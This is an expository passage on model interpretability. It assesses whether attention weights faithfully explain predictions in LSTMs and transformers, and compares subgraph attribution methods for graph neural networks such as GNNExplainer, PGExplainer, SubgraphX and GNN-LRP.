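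Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models to classify reviews, news and hospital records, to answer questions about texts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with two measures of each word's effect on the output: the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in output after removing the word. The table shows some of the average Kendall correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

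| Texts | LSTM: weights and gradients | LSTM: weights and word removal | Simple network: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records without diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

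On all but one dataset, gradients and word removal agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, and a long text has many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, but that noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and word removal. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply, found this part of the study convincing.

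An easier test for attention is whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that the attention layer receives by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this on models that classify reviews and models that sort questions by topic. They set some weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class.

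This could happen even if the ranking is right, because several sentences may each be enough for the decision. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items from the top of the ranking until the decision changed, and compared different rankings. Ranking by attention weight needed fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Ranking by the weight multiplied by its gradient often did slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone. Some transformer methods use the same product, including gradient-weighted relevance and Grad-SAM, which *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes.

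Some later evidence is more favourable to attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. In LSTMs with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, hidden states with higher weights tended to be more informative. This relationship was less reliable for scaled dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use, and for weights that were close together. Mutual information also does not show that the model used a hidden state, since the state may only correlate with the evidence that the model did use.

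The second premise is no more reliable for transformers, which have many more steps between an attention layer and the output. For example, raw attention weights barely correlated with input gradients in the DistilBERT model that Abnar and Zuidema used to test rollout.

### Whether a position still represents its word

Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed with gradients much better when the network processed each word separately. An LSTM can pass information about "not" to every later position, so when a heatmap colours only "good", the high attention weight may reflect a hidden state that mostly encodes "not good".

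Serrano and Smith tested this explanation by changing how far information could spread before the attention layer. Among models that attended directly to words, those with a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until most of the hidden states were removed. The decision changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixed each word only with close neighbours, and sooner still with no mixing at all. Without mixing, the attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This is good evidence that much of the problem comes from the mixing rather than the attention layer itself.

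Transformers mix information from different tokens at every layer. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined how much information about the original word remains at its position in BERT. They trained a linear map to turn each position's vector back into an input vector, then picked the closest token in the same sentence. Even in the last layer, this method recovered the original token 93 per cent of the time.

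They then used gradients to estimate each input token's share of the total contribution to a vector. The token at the same position as the vector contributed a median of 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed most at 30 per cent of positions.

Both results can be true, because a linear map can identify a word from a small distinctive trace of it in the vector. An auditor can therefore say that a late-layer head attended to the position of "good", but not that it used mainly the meaning of "good". The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so a share of 10.7 per cent is still about six times what perfectly even mixing would give. Brunner and colleagues also found that most of the mixed-in context comes from nearby words, so an auditor can often read a highlighted word as pointing to the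 phrase around it. The class token is an exception. Rollout exists partly to account for this mixing of context.

### Whether other weights would do

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the LSTM gave a high weight to the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave effectively the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

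For each text in all their datasets, they used an optimiser to search for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 if they put weight on entirely different tokens. Many texts had alternatives close to that maximum. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

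It is easy to find different attention weights that give the same output. Suppose three tokens would give scores of 1, 0 and −1 if each had all the attention, and the model's output is their weighted average. The output is 0 if the weights are equal, if the middle token has all the weight, or if the outer two have half each. A heatmap could therefore highlight only the middle token or only the outer two. But if the original weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is 0.97, and any other weights with that output must give the first token between 0.97 and 0.985. Concentrated weights should therefore be harder to replace. Jain and Wallace found this trend, but it was weak, and many texts with one very high weight still had very different alternatives.

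Wiegreffe and Pinter object that searching for alternative attention weights separately for each text does not show that any model would produce them, because a trained model computes its weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. They also argue that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false. If attention only has to provide "an" explanation and not "the" explanation, that explanation does not have to be unique.

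"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests on LSTM classifiers. One retrained the model with equal weights for all words to see whether it needed learned attention. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so the rest of the study excluded them. If a model does just as well without learned attention, showing that its weights can be replaced is weak evidence about attention in general, and a heatmap of those weights is of little use to an auditor.

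Training the same model from eight different random starting points showed how much its attention weights vary by chance. The weights were fairly stable for short film-review sentences. They varied a lot between runs for the hospital records of patients without diabetes, so finding very different alternative weights for those records is less surprising.

They also checked whether the weights are useful outside the original network. They gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and compared the result with the results from using the simpler model's own learned weights and from using equal weights.

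Finally, they trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original predictions with different attention. Unlike the earlier search, this model had to use one set of parameters for all texts. On full film reviews, its attention diverged from the original by an average of 0.405, while its predicted probabilities differed by an average of only 0.014 and its accuracy was unchanged.

The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The last four columns are for the simpler model.

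| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Equal weights | Own learned weights | Weights from LSTM | Weights from adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

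The simpler model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with its own, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Trained attention therefore identifies words that carry information about the label. But an auditor wants to know which words the LSTM itself relied on, and better performance in a different model doesn't show this. The adversarial models also confirm part of the original objection, that a network can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, but they found that the earlier search had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can change.

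### Non-unique weights in transformers

For transformers, the argument that weights are replaceable has a mathematical version. A head multiplies its attention weights A by a matrix T, whose rows are the tokens' vectors after the value and output matrices. In BERT, the value vectors have 64 entries, so T has a rank of at most 64. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some rows of T are combinations of others, and there are non-zero matrices N for which

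(A + N)·T = A·T

The head's output and everything the model computes from it are then the same with the weights A + N. Brunner and colleagues prove that some of these alternatives are also valid attention weights, with positive entries and rows that each add up to one. With 128 tokens, each row can change in at least 63 independent directions. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps every weight positive.

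The proof does not guarantee that the alternative weights look different, since concentrated weights may leave room only for tiny changes, as in the three-token example. The proof also does not show that the model could produce these alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that attention scores come from queries and keys, and that the size of the key vectors also limits which weights are possible. The paper proposes transformer variants that use this limit to make the weights easier to identify from the head's output.

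Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. The remainder, called effective attention, resembles the raw weights less as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the large peak on separator tokens disappears, which agrees with the finding that those tokens contribute little. But effective attention can be negative and its rows need not add up to one, so it is harder to interpret as shares of a whole.

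Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention fails because the raw weights contain a unique part that determines the head's output. This part, which they call efficient attention, is a similar projection but keeps each row's sum at one. If two sets of weights give the same output for the same T, their efficient attention is identical, which removes the problem of many equivalent heatmaps.

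Efficient attention can be negative, although they also claim to prove that it never is. In the example with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still add up to one and give an output of 0.97, but a token cannot have a share of −15 per cent. The middle token's weight also rises from 1 to 33 per cent, which would mislead an auditor about a head that had put almost all its weight on one token.

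Even if efficient attention is unique, it does not show whether later layers use the head's output. It can be calculated from that output and T alone, without the original weights, so it only re-expresses the output as token scores. Naim and Asher ran their experiments on the recurrent architecture from 2019, not on transformers. Replacing the weights with their efficient version left the predictions nearly unchanged, as the mathematics requires, while giving high weights to previously ignored words changed the predictions much more.

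### Shapley values and attention flow

Another formal dispute is over how to divide credit fairly. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a payoff among players by adding the players one at a time, recording how much each one raises the payoff, and averaging over all possible orders. With words as the players, this helps when either of two words is enough for a prediction. A test that removes one word at a time gives both a score of zero, whereas the Shapley calculation credits whichever is added first with the whole payoff, so each gets half on average. A word that never changes the payoff always scores zero.

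Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if some tokens receive more attention than others. Shapley values add up to the total payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But each attending token distributes exactly one unit of attention, so every token adds the same amount to the total and should get the same score. They say the same argument rules out attention rollout. Attention flow, however, does give Shapley values if the players are all in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow.

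The contrast depends on how the proof treats an absent token. For attention weights, it assumes that the remaining tokens receive the absent token's share. For flow, it assumes that the values are computed once and stay fixed. If the attention weights also stayed fixed, they would be Shapley values too. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the payoff is the sum of the weights of the tokens present, their Shapley values are 0.9 and 0.1. Any list of scores gives the Shapley values of a game whose payoff is the sum of the scores of the players present.

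For an audit, the payoff should be the model's prediction, but here it is the total attention flow. Attention flow depends only on attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and the classifier. A token that has no influence on the flow is guaranteed a score of zero, but a token with a large flow can still have no effect on the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend using flow alongside other explanations, and note that total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct.

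### More attention without better predictions

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested the link between attention and behaviour in language models that generate text. They hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays that carry context across a sentence. If these relays are useful because of the attention they receive, directing more attention to them should help the model use earlier words.

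They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent of its previous level. In OPT-1.3B, an open-weight model from 2022, the average went from 0.0113 to 0.0131. GPT-2 and the small Llama model did not improve. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points over short distances but got worse by up to 1.53 points over longer ones, for a net effect near zero. A larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

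Adding commas at clause boundaries did help in some models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens are useful because of the information the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. This is plausible, since a new comma gets its own vector in every layer, while extra attention only increases the use of vectors already there. But the control inserted other tokens at random places instead of at the same boundaries, so some of the benefit may come from the position.

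The study is also less decisive than its authors suggest. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. In their main comparison, the smaller Llama model lost more attention over distance than OPT-1.3B and also retrieved fewer facts, with a success rate of 58.5 per cent against 84 per cent at a distance of 80 tokens. This is what one would expect if attention mattered, yet they argue that a model's ability to retrieve facts does not depend on how quickly its attention falls with distance.

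The experiment is evidence against using average attention to measure influence, but it doesn't show that attention has no effect. Changing all heads at once can help some and disrupt others. A more targeted change can have a clear effect, such as reversing the model's answer in the banana experiment by Kamath and colleagues.

### Claims that survive

Attention weights record exactly which positions a head took information from and in what proportions it averaged their value vectors. Since information moves between tokens only through attention, a token cannot affect a prediction if a mask blocks every path from it to the output. A small weight does not rule out influence, because small contributions can add up over many heads and layers, or be decisive on their own.

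The claim that attention is one explanation among several is weaker, and its usefulness depends on the purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some definitions of explanation require only a plausible account, so the existence of alternatives is not an objection under those definitions. An auditor usually needs faithfulness as well, and then the weights are better treated as suggestions about what to test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does this with a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks whether the prediction changes. The weights only help choose which sentences to remove, and the evidence comes from removing them.

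How much a model relies on attention also depends on the task. According to the survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), attention weights mattered more for explaining models that compare two texts than for models that classify one.

Attention from a few well-chosen heads can support a stronger claim than the average over all heads. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested this on five language models, using questions for which the source of the model's answer was known. In one example, a passage falsely says that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. The model answers "Newport" without the passage, so if it answers "Ankara" with it, it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight it. Ordinary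 attention weights and integrated gradients both did badly in most of these tests. The best method used attention from heads that earlier analysis had identified as important for using context.

Even that method became less accurate as the passages got longer. When the models received two passages, both attention-based methods tended to rate the earlier one as more important, while integrated gradients and word removal tended to rate the later one as more important. An auditor can check for this bias by swapping the passages and seeing whether the highlighting moves with the text or stays in the same position.

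## Subgraph attribution in graph neural networks

In a graph neural network, the edges of the input also determine how information moves through the model. If two molecules have the same atoms but different bonds, the network passes messages along different routes in every layer. Subgraph attribution explains a prediction by identifying a small set of nodes and edges, so it can show which connections mattered as well as which nodes.

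### Message passing and the k-step neighbourhood

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write a layer of message passing as three operations, which compute the messages, combine them and update the node's vector:

hᵢ(l) = UPDATE( hᵢ(l−1), AGG{ MSG(hᵢ(l−1), hⱼ(l−1)) : j ∈ N(i) } )

Here hᵢ(l) is the vector of node i after layer l, and N(i) is the set of its neighbours. AGG is often a sum or an average, so the order of the neighbours makes no difference.

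Each layer updates a node's vector using its neighbours' vectors from the previous layer, so after k layers the vector depends only on nodes at most k steps away, called the node's k-step neighbourhood. If every node has ten neighbours, three layers reach up to 911 nodes.

Some edges inside this neighbourhood also have no effect. If two nodes are both exactly k steps from the target, a message along the edge between them would need k + 1 layers to reach the target. The edge can still have an effect in models that scale messages by the number of neighbours.

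An explanation of a prediction about one node can leave out everything outside that node's neighbourhood. For a prediction about a whole graph, the model pools all the nodes, so none can be excluded because of distance. Like the receptive field of a convolutional unit, the neighbourhood shows only what could have influenced the prediction, and some trained models barely use the edges.

### What node scores leave out

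Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, built a test set of random graphs, each with either a "house" or a ring of five nodes attached. The house is a square with a triangular roof, with five nodes and six edges. Removing the edge shared by the square and the roof turns it into the ring. A heatmap that colours all five nodes looks the same for both classes, even though only that edge distinguishes them.

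Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, point out that a node's score does not show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections. A score based on the node's initial features may also miss its role in later layers, where the node can pass on information from other nodes. Scores for single edges help but have a similar problem, because an edge may matter only when another path completes a cycle with it.

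### Masks over edges: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph G_S that preserves the model's prediction Y. Its objective is the mutual information between the two:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H measures uncertainty. Since the model is fixed, H(Y) is constant, and the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model least uncertain. But a graph with M edges has 2ᴹ subsets of edges, too many to try, so GNNExplainer lets each edge be partly present:

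1. It gives every edge in range of the target a mask value ω between 0 and 1.
2. It multiplies each message by the mask value of its edge and runs the model.
3. It adjusts the mask values by gradient descent to reduce a loss, and repeats.
4. It deletes the edges with low values and returns the rest.

The usual loss is

−log P(y | ω) + α · Σ ωᵢⱼ + β · H(ω)

where y is the predicted class. The second term penalises size, and the third pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. If α is 0.05, an edge that reduces the first term by only 0.02 is not worth keeping, while one that reduces it by 0.3 is. The size of the explanation therefore depends partly on a setting that the user chooses. In their tests on artificial graphs, Ying and colleagues set the size limit to that of the correct answer, which an auditor would not know.

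GNNExplainer also learns a mask over node features, such as the type of atom. It replaces masked features with values drawn from the data instead of zeros, because a feature whose value is already zero can still be informative, and setting it to zero would change nothing.

The link to mutual information is looser than it appears from the formula, because replacing whole subgraphs with partial edges relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the method by its results. On artificial graphs with planted patterns, it identified the right edges 17.1 per cent more accurately on average than gradients or attention weights did.

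The results on real molecules are harder to judge. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success when GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and nitrogen groups in molecules that cause mutations, but Luo, Cheng and colleagues objected that carbon rings are also common in harmless molecules.

GNNExplainer learns a new edge mask for every prediction, while PGExplainer trains one small network to produce edge masks for many graphs. For each edge, this network takes as input the vectors that the graph model computes for the two end nodes, and outputs a number ω. When the prediction is about a single node, that node's vector is also an input. A sigmoid σ turns ω into the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation.

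During training, PGExplainer samples a mask value for each edge using a random number ε between 0 and 1:

ê = σ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ )

With ω = 2 and ε = 0.1, the value is 0.45 at a temperature τ of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature brings the values close to 0 or 1 but still allows training by gradients. PGExplainer then runs the graph model on the masked graph and adjusts its own shared network so that the model's predictions match the original ones while using few edges.

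Once trained, PGExplainer needs only one pass to explain a new graph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports timings for molecules with about 25 atoms. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule, while PGExplainer took 362 seconds to train and then 0.02 seconds per molecule, so PGExplainer was faster overall from the 23rd molecule on. Because PGExplainer's shared network has learned what explanations usually look like, it may miss a rare cue, which could be a disadvantage for an auditor investigating one strange prediction.

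### Searching for connected subgraphs: SubgraphX

Masks can leave scattered edges that are hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues' SubgraphX method searches only connected subgraphs. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible choices and focuses mostly on the promising branches.

The search starts from the whole graph. Each step removes a node with its edges and, if the graph falls apart, keeps the largest piece. The round ends when the subgraph is small enough. At each step, the search picks the removal with the highest value of

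Q + λ · R · √(ΣC) / (1 + C)

Q is the average score this removal led to in earlier rounds, R is the score of the subgraph it produces, C is the number of times the search has tried this removal, and ΣC is the sum of C over all removals at that step. The second term favours removals that the search has rarely tried. In the original experiments, SubgraphX ran for 20 rounds and then returned the best small subgraph it had found.

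The score is a Shapley value, with the candidate subgraph G_S as one player and each nearby node as another:

φ(G_S) = Σ_S [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · [ f(S ∪ G_S) − f(S) ]

P is the set of players, S runs over all groups of the other players, and f is the model's predicted probability. For a model with L layers, SubgraphX includes only nodes within L steps of the candidate, and it samples 100 groups instead of trying them all. Explaining each molecule took 78 seconds, compared with 865 seconds when the sampling covered the whole graph and more than 10 hours without sampling.

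To compute f for a group, SubgraphX sets the features of all absent nodes to zero but keeps their edges, because graph models are very sensitive to structural changes. An absent node can therefore still pass on its neighbours' information from the second layer onwards. As a result, the score tests node features better than connections, which is a drawback if the audit is about the connections.

Of the three methods, SubgraphX needs the least access to the model. It uses only inputs, outputs and the number of layers. GNNExplainer also needs gradients for the edges, and PGExplainer needs the node vectors.

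### Relevance over walks

GNN-LRP (Schnake et al.) attributes a model's prediction to walks through the graph. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the computation, along which information travels to the output. A walk can stay at the same node for a layer, because nodes also keep some of their own information.

Suppose three nodes form a chain a–b–c and have the values 3, 1 and 0. In each of two layers, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own, and the output is the final value of c. After the first layer, b has 4 and c has 1, so the output is 1 + 4 = 5.

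| Walk | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|
| a → b → c | 3 |
| b → b → c | 1 |
| b → c → c | 1 |
| c → b → c | 0 |
| c → c → c | 0 |

Removing b lowers the output from 5 to 0, because a can reach c only through b. This is visible in the list of walks, where every contributing walk passes through b. It is not visible when the walks are added up by their first node, which gives a score of 3 for a and 2 for b and could suggest that removing b would lower the output by only 2.

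In a real network, GNN-LRP works backwards from the output with the proportional rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, but records the route instead of adding all routes together. For a common type of graph network, the rule is

R(j, K, L, …) = Σ_k [ λ_JK hⱼ wⱼₖ / Σ_J Σⱼ λ_JK hⱼ wⱼₖ ] · R(k, L, …)

Here j is a neuron of node J, k is a neuron of the next node K, hⱼ is the activation of j, wⱼₖ is the weight connecting the two neurons, and λ_JK is the strength of the edge. In practice, the method increases the positive weights in this formula to make the scores less noisy.

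Schnake and colleagues tested the explanations by adding nodes in the order that should raise the output fastest, or removing them in the order that should change it least. GNN-LRP came first in 13 of 14 comparisons, and GNNExplainer came first in the other. GNN-LRP's lead over GNNExplainer was often small. In one test of adding nodes, for example, they scored 2.72 and 2.65.

The main difficulty is the number of walks. With ten neighbours per node, 1,331 walks lead to a given node over three layers, and about 1.8 million over six. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a search that avoids listing them all and whose running time grows only polynomially with depth. The search finds the most relevant neuron-level walks exactly, but the most relevant node-level walks only approximately.

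He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give an exact algorithm for finding the top walk between nodes. They tested it on a model that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one, where the correct explanation is the shortest path between them. The exact algorithm found the whole path in 99.07 per cent of cases, compared with 91.12 per cent for an approximate algorithm, and both took about the same time.

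### Attention weights in graph attention networks

A graph attention network computes a weight for each of a node's neighbours and for the node itself, then takes a weighted average of their vectors. Researchers often average these weights over the layers and use them as edge scores. Ying and colleagues objected that this gives an edge the same score for every prediction, although the edge may be essential to one node's prediction and irrelevant to another's.

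Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, address this with a method called GATT. It unfolds the target's neighbourhood into a computation tree, with the target at the root and each node's neighbours, along with a copy of the node itself, one level below it. The same edge can appear several times in this tree. For each appearance, GATT multiplies the edge's weight by the weights on the rest of the route to the root, and then adds up the results. For a model with L layers and attention matrices A(1) to A(L), the score of the edge from i to j for target v is

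φ(i, j) = Σₘ [ A(L) · … · A(m+1) ]ᵥⱼ · A(m)ⱼᵢ

In one of the paper's examples, an edge leads directly to the target and has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information that crosses the edge in the first layer must stay at the target in the second, where the target's weight for itself is 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, while the plain average of its two weights is 0.575. Averaging also counts weights that cannot affect the target, such as the last-layer weight of an edge that ends at another node.

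GATT multiplies attention matrices much as attention rollout does. It also leaves out the vectors that the weights are applied to, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable", but their results support this for only one of the two main models they tested. For GAT, the correlation between an edge's score and the drop in confidence after weakening that edge was 0.69 to 0.88 across seven datasets. For GATv2, a later version with a different attention formula, it was 0.03 to 0.27. GATT still beat the plain average in nearly all of these tests, and it was better at predicting whether the class would change than how far the confidence would fall.

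The way they weakened edges may have affected these figures. They set an edge's raw attention score to zero before the softmax, because deleting the edge would give the model an unfamiliar input. If a node has two incoming edges with raw scores of 2 and 0, setting the first score to zero lowers that edge's weight from 0.88 to 0.5. But if the scores are −2 and 0, the same change raises the first edge's weight from 0.12 to 0.5, which strengthens an edge the test should weaken.

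### Two copies of the same motif

Suppose a model calls a molecule harmful with a probability of 0.9 if it contains at least one complete nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms), and 0.1 otherwise. A molecule with two such groups, A and B, gives very different results depending on the method:

| Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability when only this group is removed | 0 | 0 |
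| Shapley value with the two groups as players | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SubgraphX score, groups within range of each other | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| SubgraphX score, groups out of range | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction | either one | or the other |

As with two words that are each enough for a prediction, removing one group changes nothing, and the Shapley values split the 0.8 evenly.

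SubgraphX gives a different value because it treats A as one player but each of B's three atoms as a separate player. A adds nothing only if all three atoms of B have joined before it, which happens in a quarter of all orders, so A gets three quarters of 0.8, or 0.6. If B is too far from A to count as a neighbour, SubgraphX sets B's features to zero in every comparison, and A gets the full 0.8. The SubgraphX score is therefore not a reliable way to detect a second copy.

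When either of two groups of atoms is sufficient for the prediction, a search for the smallest sufficient subgraph returns only one. GNNExplainer's size penalty favors this result, since keeping both groups increases the penalty and barely improves the prediction. Which group it keeps can depend on the random starting values of the mask. PGExplainer gives both groups the same edge probabilities if their atoms have identical vectors, so it can't select one over the other.

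A subgraph explanation may omit an objectionable reason for a prediction when another reason is sufficient on its own. For example, a fraud model might flag an account for both a suspicious payment and a link to a relative's account, when either would be enough. An explanation that contains only the payment does not show that the model ignores the relative. The auditor can check by deleting the subgraph that the method found and rerunning the model. If the prediction stays the same, the remaining graph contains other sufficient evidence, and a second search may find it.

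### Keeping or removing the subgraph

Two scores separate these cases. Sufficiency measures whether the subgraph is enough by itself, and necessity measures whether the model needs it:

loss when keeping only the subgraph = f(G) − f(G_S)

loss when removing the subgraph = f(G) − f(G without G_S)

A sufficient subgraph has a small loss in the first test, and a necessary one has a large loss in the second. In the example, group A alone has a loss of 0 in both tests, so it is sufficient but not necessary. The two groups together have losses of 0 and 0.8, so they are both sufficient and necessary. The whole graph would also do well on both tests, so the tests fairly compare only subgraphs of similar size.

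The choice of test can favour one method. On 50 molecules, Yuan and colleagues found that removing the subgraphs chosen by SubgraphX lowered the model's prediction by an average of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. This tests whether a subgraph is necessary for the prediction, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer optimise for subgraphs that are sufficient for it. SubgraphX had an advantage because its own score already measures how much the prediction differs with and without the subgraph.

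Both tests also run the model on unusual graphs. A nitro group without the rest of the molecule is unlike anything in the training data, and so is a molecule with a gap where a ring used to be. A model that combines messages or pools nodes by summing also gets much smaller totals from a small subgraph, and this alone may change the prediction.

Partial masks have the same problem. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, masked graphs according to the known correct explanations and found that the model's internal representation still moved away from the original. They attribute this to masks shrinking the messages. If an edge carries 20 per cent of the total squared length of the messages in a layer, a mask value of 0.5 reduces that total by 15 per cent. The shrinkage need not accumulate across layers in every network, because masking a message that suppresses others can make later messages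 larger. In their measurements, however, the gap between the masked and original representations widened from layer to layer.

Their alternative mixes each message m with a random vector r of the same length:

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · r

The squared length stays the same on average, but a lower ρ leaves less of the original information. On eight benchmarks, the resulting explanations had 8.67 per cent higher recall than those of the best competing method. Although the method corrects the size of the messages, they are still unrealistic because the random vectors differ from those the model was trained on.

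### What edge gradients explain

Several of these methods are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. He and colleagues compared them with the edge gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the weight of an edge changes slightly:

gradient(i, j) = ∂f / ∂ωᵢⱼ

GNNExplainer adjusts its mask by following such gradients. He and colleagues prove that, ignoring the penalties in the loss, the best mask value for an edge considered alone is 1 if its gradient is positive for every mask value from 0 to 1, and 0 if its gradient is always negative. Edges with gradients of 2, 0.1 and −1 would therefore get mask values of 1, 1 and 0, which hides the large difference between the first two.

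GNNExplainer also discards negative evidence. He and colleagues trained a one-layer model to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's mask was almost identical to one that kept every edge with a positive gradient (cosine similarity 0.998). It removed the edges that counted against the predicted colour along with those that made no difference. Running it again for the opposite colour recovered the negative evidence, and an auditor can do the same with any two-class model.

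The similarity fell to 0.85 in the four-layer infection model. On real datasets, few gradients changed sign between mask values of 0 and 1 for node classification, but almost all did for graph classification, so the proof's condition does not hold in that case. The proofs also treat each edge separately and mostly cover linear models, so they do not address cases like the two nitro groups.

Other methods are also related. In a linear model, the gradient for an edge in one layer equals the effect of removing it from that layer. In the chain example, both are 3 for the edge from a to b in the first layer. The edge scores in EiG-Search, a recent search method, equal the effect of removing one edge at a time. GOAt, which splits the output into many products, adds up scores for walks much as a simpler version of GNN-LRP would.

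If two explainers follow the same gradients, their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct. Edge gradients are a useful baseline because they need only one backward pass, and auditors should check what a slower method adds to them.

### Message flows and combined edges in 2026

Feng, Yang and colleagues introduced FSX in January 2026. It combines scores for single messages with a Shapley-like calculation. FSX weakens the message along one edge in one layer at a time and records the absolute change in the output. The messages with the largest effects determine a small subgraph, and FSX then divides the credit among its nodes. Groups of nodes count for more if they contain edges that carried important messages.

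Limiting the second step to a small subgraph saves time, but the first step is slower than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes a single forward pass, while the published algorithm runs the model once per edge in each layer, or 150 times for a graph with 50 directed edges and a three-layer model. Taking the absolute change also hides whether a message supported or opposed the prediction. In the molecule with two nitro groups, weakening one message would change little, so FSX could drop both groups before the Shapley-like step.

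In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) test edges in groups. They argue that a nitro group loses its meaning if a method scores its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds separately. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into pieces around the nodes with the most neighbours and splits a piece further if this raises the combined ratio of edges to nodes. It then removes each piece, and each edge between pieces, and keeps those whose removal has a larger effect than removing a single edge does on average.

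The division into pieces depends only on the shape of the graph, so it may split a group that the model treats as a unit. A large piece also more easily exceeds the average for one edge. If the two nitro groups end up in different pieces, removing either piece alone would still change nothing.

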